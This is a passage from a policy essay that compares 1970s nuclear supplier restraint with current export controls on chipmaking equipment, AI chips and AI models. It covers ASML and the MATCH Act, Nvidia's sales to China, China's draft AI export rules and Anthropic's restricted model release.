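The Dutch and Japanese rules name no target country, although both governments adopted them after talks with the United States about China. The Dutch criticized the American restrictions in 2023 but introduced their own that year and have tightened them several times since (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*).

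Washington's strongest legal tool is the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. If a Dutch or Japanese firm makes a machine using American software or equipment, the United States can claim authority over where it is exported. Under a related rule, American export controls normally cover a foreign product bound for China if American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value, but in October 2023 the United States lowered that threshold to zero for some lithography machines.

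As a reward for cooperation, the December 2024 exemptions let the Netherlands and Japan run their own licensing as long as they kept similar controls.

### What the toolmakers lost

ASML's sales to China rose as the controls tightened. The table's figures up to 2024 come from the company's annual accounts. The 2025 figure for China is estimated from China's share of machine sales, and the 2026 figures are based on the company's forecasts.

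| Year | Total sales | Sales to China | Sales elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €21.2 billion | €2.9 billion | €18.3 billion |
| 2023 | €27.6 billion | €7.3 billion | €20.3 billion |
| 2024 | €28.3 billion | €10.2 billion | €18.1 billion |
| 2025 | €32.7 billion | about €9.5 billion | about €23 billion |
| 2026 | about €44.5 billion | about €9 billion | about €35.5 billion |

The rise had several causes. Chinese factories were expanding their output of older chips, which the rules mostly did not restrict. ASML had a backlog of Chinese orders and could fill it when other customers delayed theirs. Buyers who expected tighter rules also had reason to stock up, much as the exemption for signed contracts in the London talks had created a reason to sign quickly.

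The American and Japanese firms also lost orders from advanced Chinese factories, but for a while orders for permitted equipment more than replaced them. After the rule of October 2022, Lam Research warned investors that it would lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion of sales in 2023. Applied Materials sold about $7.2 billion of goods and services to China in its 2023 financial year, almost the same as the year before, and about $10 billion in 2024. China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales rose from about a quarter in the year to March 2023 to about 44 percent in the following year.

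TrendForce, citing Bloomberg, reported that China provided 42 percent of ASML's sales in the third quarter of 2025, up from 27 percent in the previous quarter. But that October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said he expected Chinese sales to "decline significantly" in 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip* (2025).

AI demand made up for this many times over. In October 2025 ASML (2025) said only that its total sales in 2026 would not be lower than in 2025. In January ASML (2026) forecast €34 billion to €39 billion, and by July it expected €43 billion to €45 billion. The latest forecast is €44 billion to €45 billion, with sales of EUV machines growing by more than 45 percent, according to *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 金融界. On that forecast, sales to China fall by a little over €1 billion from 2024 to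 2026, while sales elsewhere rise by about €17 billion.

ASML now has more orders than it can fill. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports a quarterly profit of €5 billion, up from €2.1 billion a year earlier, and a plan to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027. Refusing one customer may therefore only mean serving another sooner, whereas Kraftwerk Union had no such backlog.

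However, the boom has been strongest in EUV machines, which China could not buy anyway. If China stopped ordering DUV machines, other customers might not want all of them. The accounts also don't show how many EUV machines China would have bought. Ten machines at roughly €200 million each would have brought in about €2 billion a year, although ASML might have had to take them from other customers.

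### What the MATCH Act would do

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) on 2 April. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) followed on 13 April, with two sponsors from each party. Both versions set deadlines that run from the day the act becomes law:

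1. Within 60 days, American officials list the equipment to control and the factories to cut off.
2. Within 90 days, they brief Congress on their talks with allied suppliers and on possible incentives.
3. Within 150 days, they report which allied suppliers have matched the American controls and which have not.
4. For those that have not, the United States extends its own controls to their equipment.

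Officials may postpone the 150-day deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to comply. They must also report what they have done to stop China from stockpiling in the meantime.

The bill has two kinds of control. The first covers equipment anywhere in China and a few other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, if none of them can make it in high volume and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The Senate version defines sufficient volume as 75 percent of their current demand. Both versions always include immersion DUV machines, and the House version includes them "regardless of overlay", meaning how precisely a machine lines up one layer with another. That closes a gap in the earlier Dutch and American rules, which used overlay to separate newer machines from older ones.

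The second kind covers particular factories. It would block almost any item containing American technology from going to plants that make advanced chips, any plant owned by companies such as Huawei, and Chinese firms that make chipmaking tools. Foreign-owned factories already in China would be exempt as long as they stay foreign-owned.

The United States could extend its controls to an ally's machines by claiming authority over the machines themselves or by restricting the use of essential American components inside them. It could lift these controls once the ally adopted equivalent ones, but would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its rules.

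Servicing may matter as much as sales. The bill defines servicing to include installation, repair, software updates, training and remote advice, and both original versions require a licence that officials would normally refuse. Negotiators appear to have softened this rule. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools but would not face an outright ban. The original text also required licences, so the change probably means that officials would no longer have to refuse them. But three days later Darroch (2026), in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, still described the bill as barring ASML from servicing machines it had already sold to Chinese customers.

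Estimates of the cost to ASML vary. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), citing the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, reports that the bill puts up to $9 billion of sales at risk, most of what ASML expects to sell in China this year. The investment bank JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent because of the bill. Ten percent of this year's expected sales would be about €4.5 billion. At ASML's gross margin of about 56 percent, that is €2.5 billion of gross profit in one year, several times the estimated total cost to France of leaving the Pakistani contract.

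The bill has advanced despite White House opposition, which Semafor reported in August 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in April. Congressional leaders later agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for a group of chip measures, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one the leaders needed. Congress had not voted as of 7 December, but Darroch expected a vote later that month.

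### The Dutch and European reply

In June 2026 the Dutch government had tried to prevent the bill by joining Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI. It hoped this would show Congress that it was already cooperating and that further restrictions on ASML were unnecessary.

That hope faded in November. The Dutch government told Politico that it was unacceptable between partners for the bill to cover ASML's sales to China, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill went "way too far" and added, "We will not simply be told what to do." He said he would ask the American administration not to enforce the bill if Congress passed it.

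Sjoerdsma's most specific objection was that the bill covers technology that cannot make AI chips, according to *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The bill is indeed broad, since it starts from whole categories of equipment and lets officials remove items. The objection is less convincing for immersion DUV machines, which SMIC has used to make AI chips. But these machines also make chips for phones and cars, and the seller cannot tell from an order which chips a factory will make. Suppliers of reprocessing plants faced a similar problem.

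The Netherlands has also tried to make this a European dispute. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that ten Dutch lawmakers wanted the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's foreign reach, and that Sjoerdsma planned to raise it with other EU trade ministers on 30 November. That day, The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act* (2026) reported that the Commission and major EU governments supported the Dutch, and that the EU was considering retaliation. A week later, Sjoerdsma decided to cut short a visit to Qatar and spend two days lobbying in Washington.

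### Who holds the chokepoint?

In the 1970s several countries could build a reprocessing plant, and the United States was losing its one strong position, the supply of enriched fuel. Today a single Dutch company makes EUV machines, the most important chipmaking equipment. China cannot buy them elsewhere, so a refusal by the Netherlands has more effect than a refusal by any one nuclear supplier could have had.

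ASML, a Dutch company, controls this chokepoint, but the United States has influence over it because American law covers parts and software it uses. Washington had a weaker version of this power over French reactors based on Westinghouse designs, but Ford gave it up in his bargains with Paris. Under the MATCH Act, the United States would use its power over ASML to compel an ally instead of trading that power away.

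Any member of the London group could block a rule, and France did so repeatedly. Under the MATCH Act, the Netherlands could not block the controls, because Washington would impose them if the Dutch government did not adopt them itself. Washington's power would still be limited, because its orders work best if the Dutch government does not obstruct them, and American chip factories need ASML's machines as much as anyone's. Rules that are too harsh would also give ASML and its suppliers a reason to replace American parts, much as unreliable American fuel contracts encouraged Europe to build its own enrichment plants.

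### A rival instead of a client

In the 1970s, the United States could ask South Korea, Pakistan and Brazil to cancel a nuclear order and offer them something in return. With lithography machines, it can put pressure only on the sellers, because it cannot ask China to stop buying.

China can also retaliate against the sellers. TrendForce notes that ASML relies on Chinese rare earths for critical components and could suffer from China's export curbs on them. No buyer in the 1970s could threaten a supplier's factories in this way, although France did worry about offending oil producers.

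The London guidelines covered sales to every state without nuclear weapons and allowed most of them if the buyer accepted inspections. The MATCH Act names a few countries that cannot buy the equipment it covers, whatever promises they make or inspections they accept. The suppliers of the 1970s agreed more easily on conditions than on refusals, which cost them much more. The United States is now asking its allies to refuse sales because of a rivalry in which it has the largest stake.

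The controls also differ in purpose. Nuclear suppliers wanted to keep buyers from ever getting a bomb. China already makes AI chips, so the equipment controls can only limit how many it makes and how good they are. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), Brian Mast, the committee's chair, said that without foreign tools China probably could not make its own advanced chips "for years to come", but he did not say what would happen after that.

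### Contracts, servicing and compensation

The nuclear suppliers exempted contracts they had already signed, but neither version of the MATCH Act does so, and its servicing rules also cover machines that ASML delivered years ago. The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 similarly changed the terms for existing customers, and it angered Europe more than any refusal to sell a new plant.

Chipmakers own their lithography machines but need the supplier's servicing to keep them running, much as reactor owners need fuel. Servicing is profitable, worth €3.3 billion to ASML worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, and it gives the supplier some power over the buyer, as American fuel did in the 1970s. A complete ban on servicing would quickly degrade Chinese production, but it would also use up this power. Requiring a licence keeps more of it, because officials can allow some work and threaten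 to stop it later.

When governments restrict a privately owned firm, its shareholders bear most of the cost, as Barnwell's owners did. Neither version of the MATCH Act sets aside money for toolmakers. The Senate version describes an agreement using "positive incentives" as "the best and most sustainable path" but doesn't specify any incentives. Ford had offered France concessions, whereas in 2026 the friendly gesture came from the Netherlands, which joined Pax Silica.

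American firms have shared the burden. The US rule of October 2022 restricted their sales before the Netherlands and Japan had comparable rules, and the MATCH Act would tighten the controls on American equipment as well. But no American company makes advanced lithography machines, so the US government is asking for limits on ASML's sales when American firms have no such sales to give up.

### Who might undercut whom?

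Between October 2022 and the summer of 2023, American toolmakers had to sell on stricter terms than their rivals, as Canada did in the 1970s. Tokyo Electron competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam Research in etching and deposition, so it could have taken orders that they had to refuse. Allied controls reduce this risk, and the bill lists "a level global playing field" among its aims. Baumgartner also presented the bill as a way to protect American workers. Europeans therefore have some grounds to suspect a commercial motive, as they did in the 1970s. But that motive is a weak explanation for the pressure on ASML, because no American competitor would take over its Chinese customers.

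The more serious competition comes from China itself. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the bill would speed up Chinese development of competing machines. Both the company and the newspaper have an interest in making that claim. But Brazil and India did build equipment that suppliers had denied them, and China has far more money and engineers than they had. China was already supporting its own toolmakers before the bill, so it is unclear how much the bill would add to that effort.

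The bill tries to deal with this by cutting off Chinese toolmakers from foreign parts. It would also exempt some equipment that China can already make, where refusing to sell would no longer deny China the technology. But the bill tests what China can make only as of the day it becomes law, and equipment on the minimum list stays covered regardless. If a Chinese immersion machine became good enough two years later, ASML would still be barred from selling against it in China. The House version expires after five years, which would force Congress to reconsider the controls, while the Senate version has no end date.

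### Quiet and public pressure

The Dutch made their earlier concessions mostly through quiet talks. The government blocked the first EUV machine by not renewing a licence, and the United States, Japan and the Netherlands did not publish the understanding they reached in January 2023. This let Dutch ministers present the later rules as their own security policy, as France had wanted to do in 1976.

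The MATCH Act has made this much harder, because the Netherlands would now visibly be meeting an American deadline if it adopted the controls. Sjoerdsma's complaint that Dutch policy should not be dictated from abroad resembles Schmidt's reply to Carter in 1977. Carter's campaign was also public, but he never told Bonn exactly what it would lose. The bill specifies what will happen to the Dutch and when, so in that respect it is more like the threat to South Korea's reactor loan.

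The Dutch record so far supports the view that business interests explain much of what sellers do. The Netherlands, a protected ally with full order books, accepted export restrictions, whereas West Germany, with an idle nuclear industry, had refused them. Business interests explain the Dutch resistance of 2026 less well, because it came in ASML's best year. By then the restrictions threatened much of an existing business, rather than a few machines that China had never received, and the demand for them had become an open challenge to Dutch sovereignty. These changes happened at about the same time, so this case alone doesn't show how much each contributed to the resistance.

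The administration could also enforce the MATCH Act less strictly than its text requires. Carter and his successors exempted the European Community from parts of the 1978 act year after year, and Sjoerdsma's plan to ask the administration not to enforce the MATCH Act depends on similar leniency. The bill allows only one short delay, but it also lets officials accept allied policies with "the same practical effect" as American ones. An administration that opposed the bill could interpret that phrase broadly.

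## What does the nuclear record imply for restraint in AI?

If AI sales to foreign buyers are a small part of a growing business, governments will probably give up some of them, as nuclear suppliers did in the 1970s. The nuclear cases are much weaker evidence that a leading country would stop developing AI at home. Almost no nuclear supplier gave up anything comparable, and no outside power could press the United States or China the way the United States pressed South Korea.

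### Selling, building and releasing

Restraint can mean a country refusing to sell a technology to others or to build it at home, or a company withholding its own product.

| Restraint | Nuclear example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell to others | France withdraws from its contract with Pakistan | The United States limits chip sales to China |
| Refusing to build at home | The United States defers commercial reprocessing | A pause in training more powerful models |
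| A company withholding its own product | None in these cases | Anthropic limits the release of Claude Mythos Preview |

Nearly all the nuclear cases are refusals to sell. France and West Germany kept building reactors for themselves, and France kept building bombs. The main example of a supplier's restraint at home is the American deferral of reprocessing, which was already a poor business.

A pause in AI development would demand more. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, proposes using control over computing power as a "pause button", which would stop the work that AI companies consider most valuable. South Korea did give up a plant and then a weapons program that its president badly wanted, but the country depended on American troops and credit.

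The nuclear firms in these cases wanted to sell, and governments held them back, as Washington did with Bechtel in Brazil.

### The case for the nuclear model

Writers who want to copy nuclear export control usually start with hardware. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes treating advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". Chips and fissile material are both hard to make, and training a powerful model takes many chips, much as a bomb takes a certain amount of fissile material. Because chips are physical objects, governments can track them and stop smugglers, which is much harder with algorithms and data. The paper names the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a model and credits export controls with helping to make catastrophes from weapons of mass destruction rare.

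Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that AI has fewer suppliers to coordinate. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the NPT. The proposal assumes that more computing power will keep producing better models.

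Others support hardware controls more cautiously. The researcher Lennart Heim told CyberScoop that they were not the best form of governance imaginable but "the best one we have available". According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), AI and nuclear technology both need scarce physical inputs but are otherwise more different than alike.

Belfield is right about supply chains, and ASML's monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines is the clearest example. The comparison with uranium is weaker, because a bomb maker must physically have the material, while an AI developer can rent chips in another country. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia chips that the United States bans from export to China. An export lawyer it cites thinks the training may have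 happened in data centers outside China.

AI also lacks inspectors. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), chip controls depend on governments being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, detect smuggling through third countries and block access through cloud services. The controls provide none of these abilities. Nuclear suppliers could agree on conditions fairly easily because the IAEA could check them. Without similar checks on chips, a government more often has to choose between making a risky sale and giving up valuable business.

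The Nuclear Suppliers Group is also an imperfect model for restraint in AI. Its first guidelines did not stop France from signing a nuclear export deal with Pakistan, and the group did not require full-scope safeguards until 1992.

### The case against it

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They argue that technical knowledge in AI is easy to copy and that expertise slightly behind the frontier is already spreading. Chinese companies have strong economic reasons to catch up. Chips are only one input, and better algorithms can get more out of the same hardware. If adding computing power alone stops producing breakthroughs, controls on the best chips may not hold anyone back for long.

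Nuclear knowledge spread too, but more slowly. By Khan's account, Pakistan needed about nine years to be able to explode a device, even with copied centrifuge designs. Anyone with enough storage can copy a published AI model in the time it takes to download. The objection is therefore very strong against controls on models that are already public, but weaker against controls on chipmaking machines, because a rival also has to reproduce the skills of many specialized suppliers. Even a temporary lead can be useful, as the delay to South Korea's program was.

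Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) praises the IAEA's inspections of civilian nuclear sites but still rejects the model for AI, pointing to the fear of nuclear war that was present from early in the nuclear age. RWTH Aachen's historical essay *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* agrees that AI has had no Hiroshima, but warns that it is too simple to credit nonproliferation to that shock. The dates support this warning, since the NPT came 23 years after Hiroshima and American officials proposed talks among suppliers two months before India's test.

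Critics also object that AI is a general-purpose technology, and this is the hardest objection to answer because nuclear suppliers could withhold a reprocessing plant and still sell the reactor, but the same AI chip can help design a weapon or translate a novel.

Most of this debate is about whether controls would work. Recent American decisions on chips are the most direct evidence on a separate question, whether governments would accept the cost.

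### American chip sales to China

The Trump administration has repeatedly changed its mind about which chips Nvidia may sell to China. In April 2025 it halted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet earlier American limits, and three months later it reversed itself, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. That August, President Trump announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales.

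Later that year, after a summit with China's leader, Xi Jinping, Trump said he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that from January 2026 US officials reviewed each export application individually and approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba and ByteDance. The chips, made in Taiwan, passed through the United States on their way to China, and the US government charged a 25 percent tariff on them.

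Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If the tariff applied to the full price, the government would have collected:

$2.4 billion × 0.25 = $600 million

Nuclear suppliers demanded inspections, which made a sale somewhat safer. A tariff on AI chips doesn't limit how the buyer uses them, and it gives the government a small financial reason to keep the sales going.

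Officials also seem to have wanted the sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, pressured staff to speed up approvals. Yet in July 2026 Kessler told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

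Much of the resistance came from the buyer's government in Beijing, which wanted Chinese companies to use Chinese chips and so licensed imports case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each buyer had American permission for up to about 100,000 H200s but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. By November about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong. This resistance has no parallel in the nuclear cases, because Pakistan and Brazil wanted everything their suppliers would sell.

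On 16 November the United States tightened its rules again. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data center in the world if they know it will supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of smuggling. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence, so the rule affects existing business, as the American nuclear export act of 1978 did.

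The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested the commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Kissinger had similarly put relations with Brazil and West Germany ahead of nonproliferation.

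A day after the new rule, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping H200s to China and had no current plans to resume. It did not explain why. The halt cost little compared with Nvidia's total revenue for the quarter, which Xinhua put at $115.8 billion:

$2.4 billion ÷ $115.8 billion = about 2 percent

The rule on data centers is a better test of whether Washington will give up revenue. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-center revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion, which is 10 to 14 percent of that revenue at the current rate. But Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, cited a backlog of orders for newer chips and expected no damage to total revenue.

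Washington has therefore been willing, though not consistently, to restrict sales that Nvidia can probably replace. The same rule formally repealed an earlier American control on exporting the weights of some AI models (the learned numbers that make a model work). Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

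### China's draft controls

China proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026, covering 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, reports that the draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for national defense or critical infrastructure. Models with at least 2 trillion parameters, or with certain world-leading capabilities, could face restrictions. At least two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, have more than 2 trillion parameters.

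The exemptions protect much of the industry's foreign business. The controls would cover running a restricted model on servers abroad but not using it through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that within a week, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them overseas.

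This resembles French policy after 1976, when France stopped offering reprocessing plants but sold reprocessing as a service at La Hague. A Chinese company could likewise keep its best model at home and charge foreigners to use it. That might bring in more money than giving the model away, so the draft is weak evidence that Beijing would sacrifice revenue. China would, however, lose some influence over foreign developers who build on its free models.

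The commerce ministry said the controls would help prevent misuse and keep AI "under human control". The Global Times, a state-run paper, also quotes a professor who wants to stop other countries from picking out China's most advanced technologies. The Straits Times opinion article *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is not cutting off its models now but is making clear that it can. In August, Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) had judged that China was still undecided on how to balance openness and control, and the draft does not settle that question.

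### Anthropic holds back a model

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability. The company gave the model to selected organizations, in a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their own software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI (2026) examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

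On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The restriction therefore delayed most sales by about two months. That probably cost Anthropic some revenue, but it could keep selling its older models.

The closest nuclear parallel to Anthropic's decision is the French offer to redesign Pakistan's plant so that it would not produce pure plutonium. In both cases the seller looked for a safer version of a product it still wanted to sell. Anthropic also kept developing new models, so its decision was not a pause.

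Then, in June, the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for national security reasons. Chan reports that the request was later lifted. This restriction was closer to a nuclear export control because it excluded people by nationality instead of limiting what the model would do.

### Does AI have the conditions that helped in the 1970s?

Nuclear suppliers could negotiate common rules because there were few of them. Advanced chips and chipmaking machines have even fewer suppliers, but AI models have more. Webster notes that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot compete with OpenAI and Anthropic by offering cheaper models that customers can run themselves. Chinese chipmakers are also taking over their home market from Nvidia.

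AI has had no single event as visible as India's nuclear test. Mythos Preview was a warning about what a model could do. The Megaspeed scandal, which was about smuggling, helped bring about a new rule but gave other governments no obvious reason to restrict their own companies.

Nuclear suppliers could also stop selling the dangerous item, reprocessing plants, without giving up their main business, because the plants brought in much less than reactors. Chipmakers could likewise stop selling to one country and keep their main business. But a pause in frontier development would affect AI companies' main business, because they compete mainly on how good their newest models are.

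AI sellers have substitutes to offer for now. Nvidia can sell newer chips elsewhere, and Chinese companies can sell access to their models. During a pause, companies could keep selling their existing models, but these would lose value quickly if a competitor kept training better ones. A slump in demand would also make export restrictions more painful, as it did for Kraftwerk Union.

The last condition was a patron with leverage. The United States has leverage over the Netherlands, whose exports of chipmaking equipment it wants to restrict further, and over countries that need American chips. Nobody has comparable leverage over the United States or China, so those two would have to restrain each other, much as France and West Germany each found it easier to give up reprocessing exports once the other was willing to do the same. Chan reports progress in Chinese-American talks on AI safety and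 on a system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. But a government can hide a training run more easily than the sale of a large nuclear plant, so each would find it harder to trust that the other had stopped.

### What can a few cases rule out?

We cannot estimate how often governments give up profitable technology from a handful of decisions in one decade. Of the three disputed contracts for reprocessing plants, South Korea's and Pakistan's ended and Brazil's survived. Even if these were independent random cases, which they were not, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate at which such contracts end would be about 9 to 99 percent.

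But one case is enough to disprove a claim that something always or never happens. The nuclear cases rule out several claims that people might make about AI:

- Governments never give up a signed sale for security reasons. France did so in Pakistan, and paid compensation.
- A rival always takes a refused order. Nobody replaced France in Pakistan on the same terms, although West Germany did take Canada's place in Argentina.
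- An ally that depends on American protection always gives way. West Germany did not.
- Refusing one sensitive technology is enough to stop a weapons program. Pakistan got its bomb by another route.

The cases don't rule out a pause in AI development, because no supplier tried anything similar and failed. But they don't show that a pause is feasible either. The United States gave up reprocessing when it offered little profit, whereas AI companies would have to pause while demand for their products was growing.
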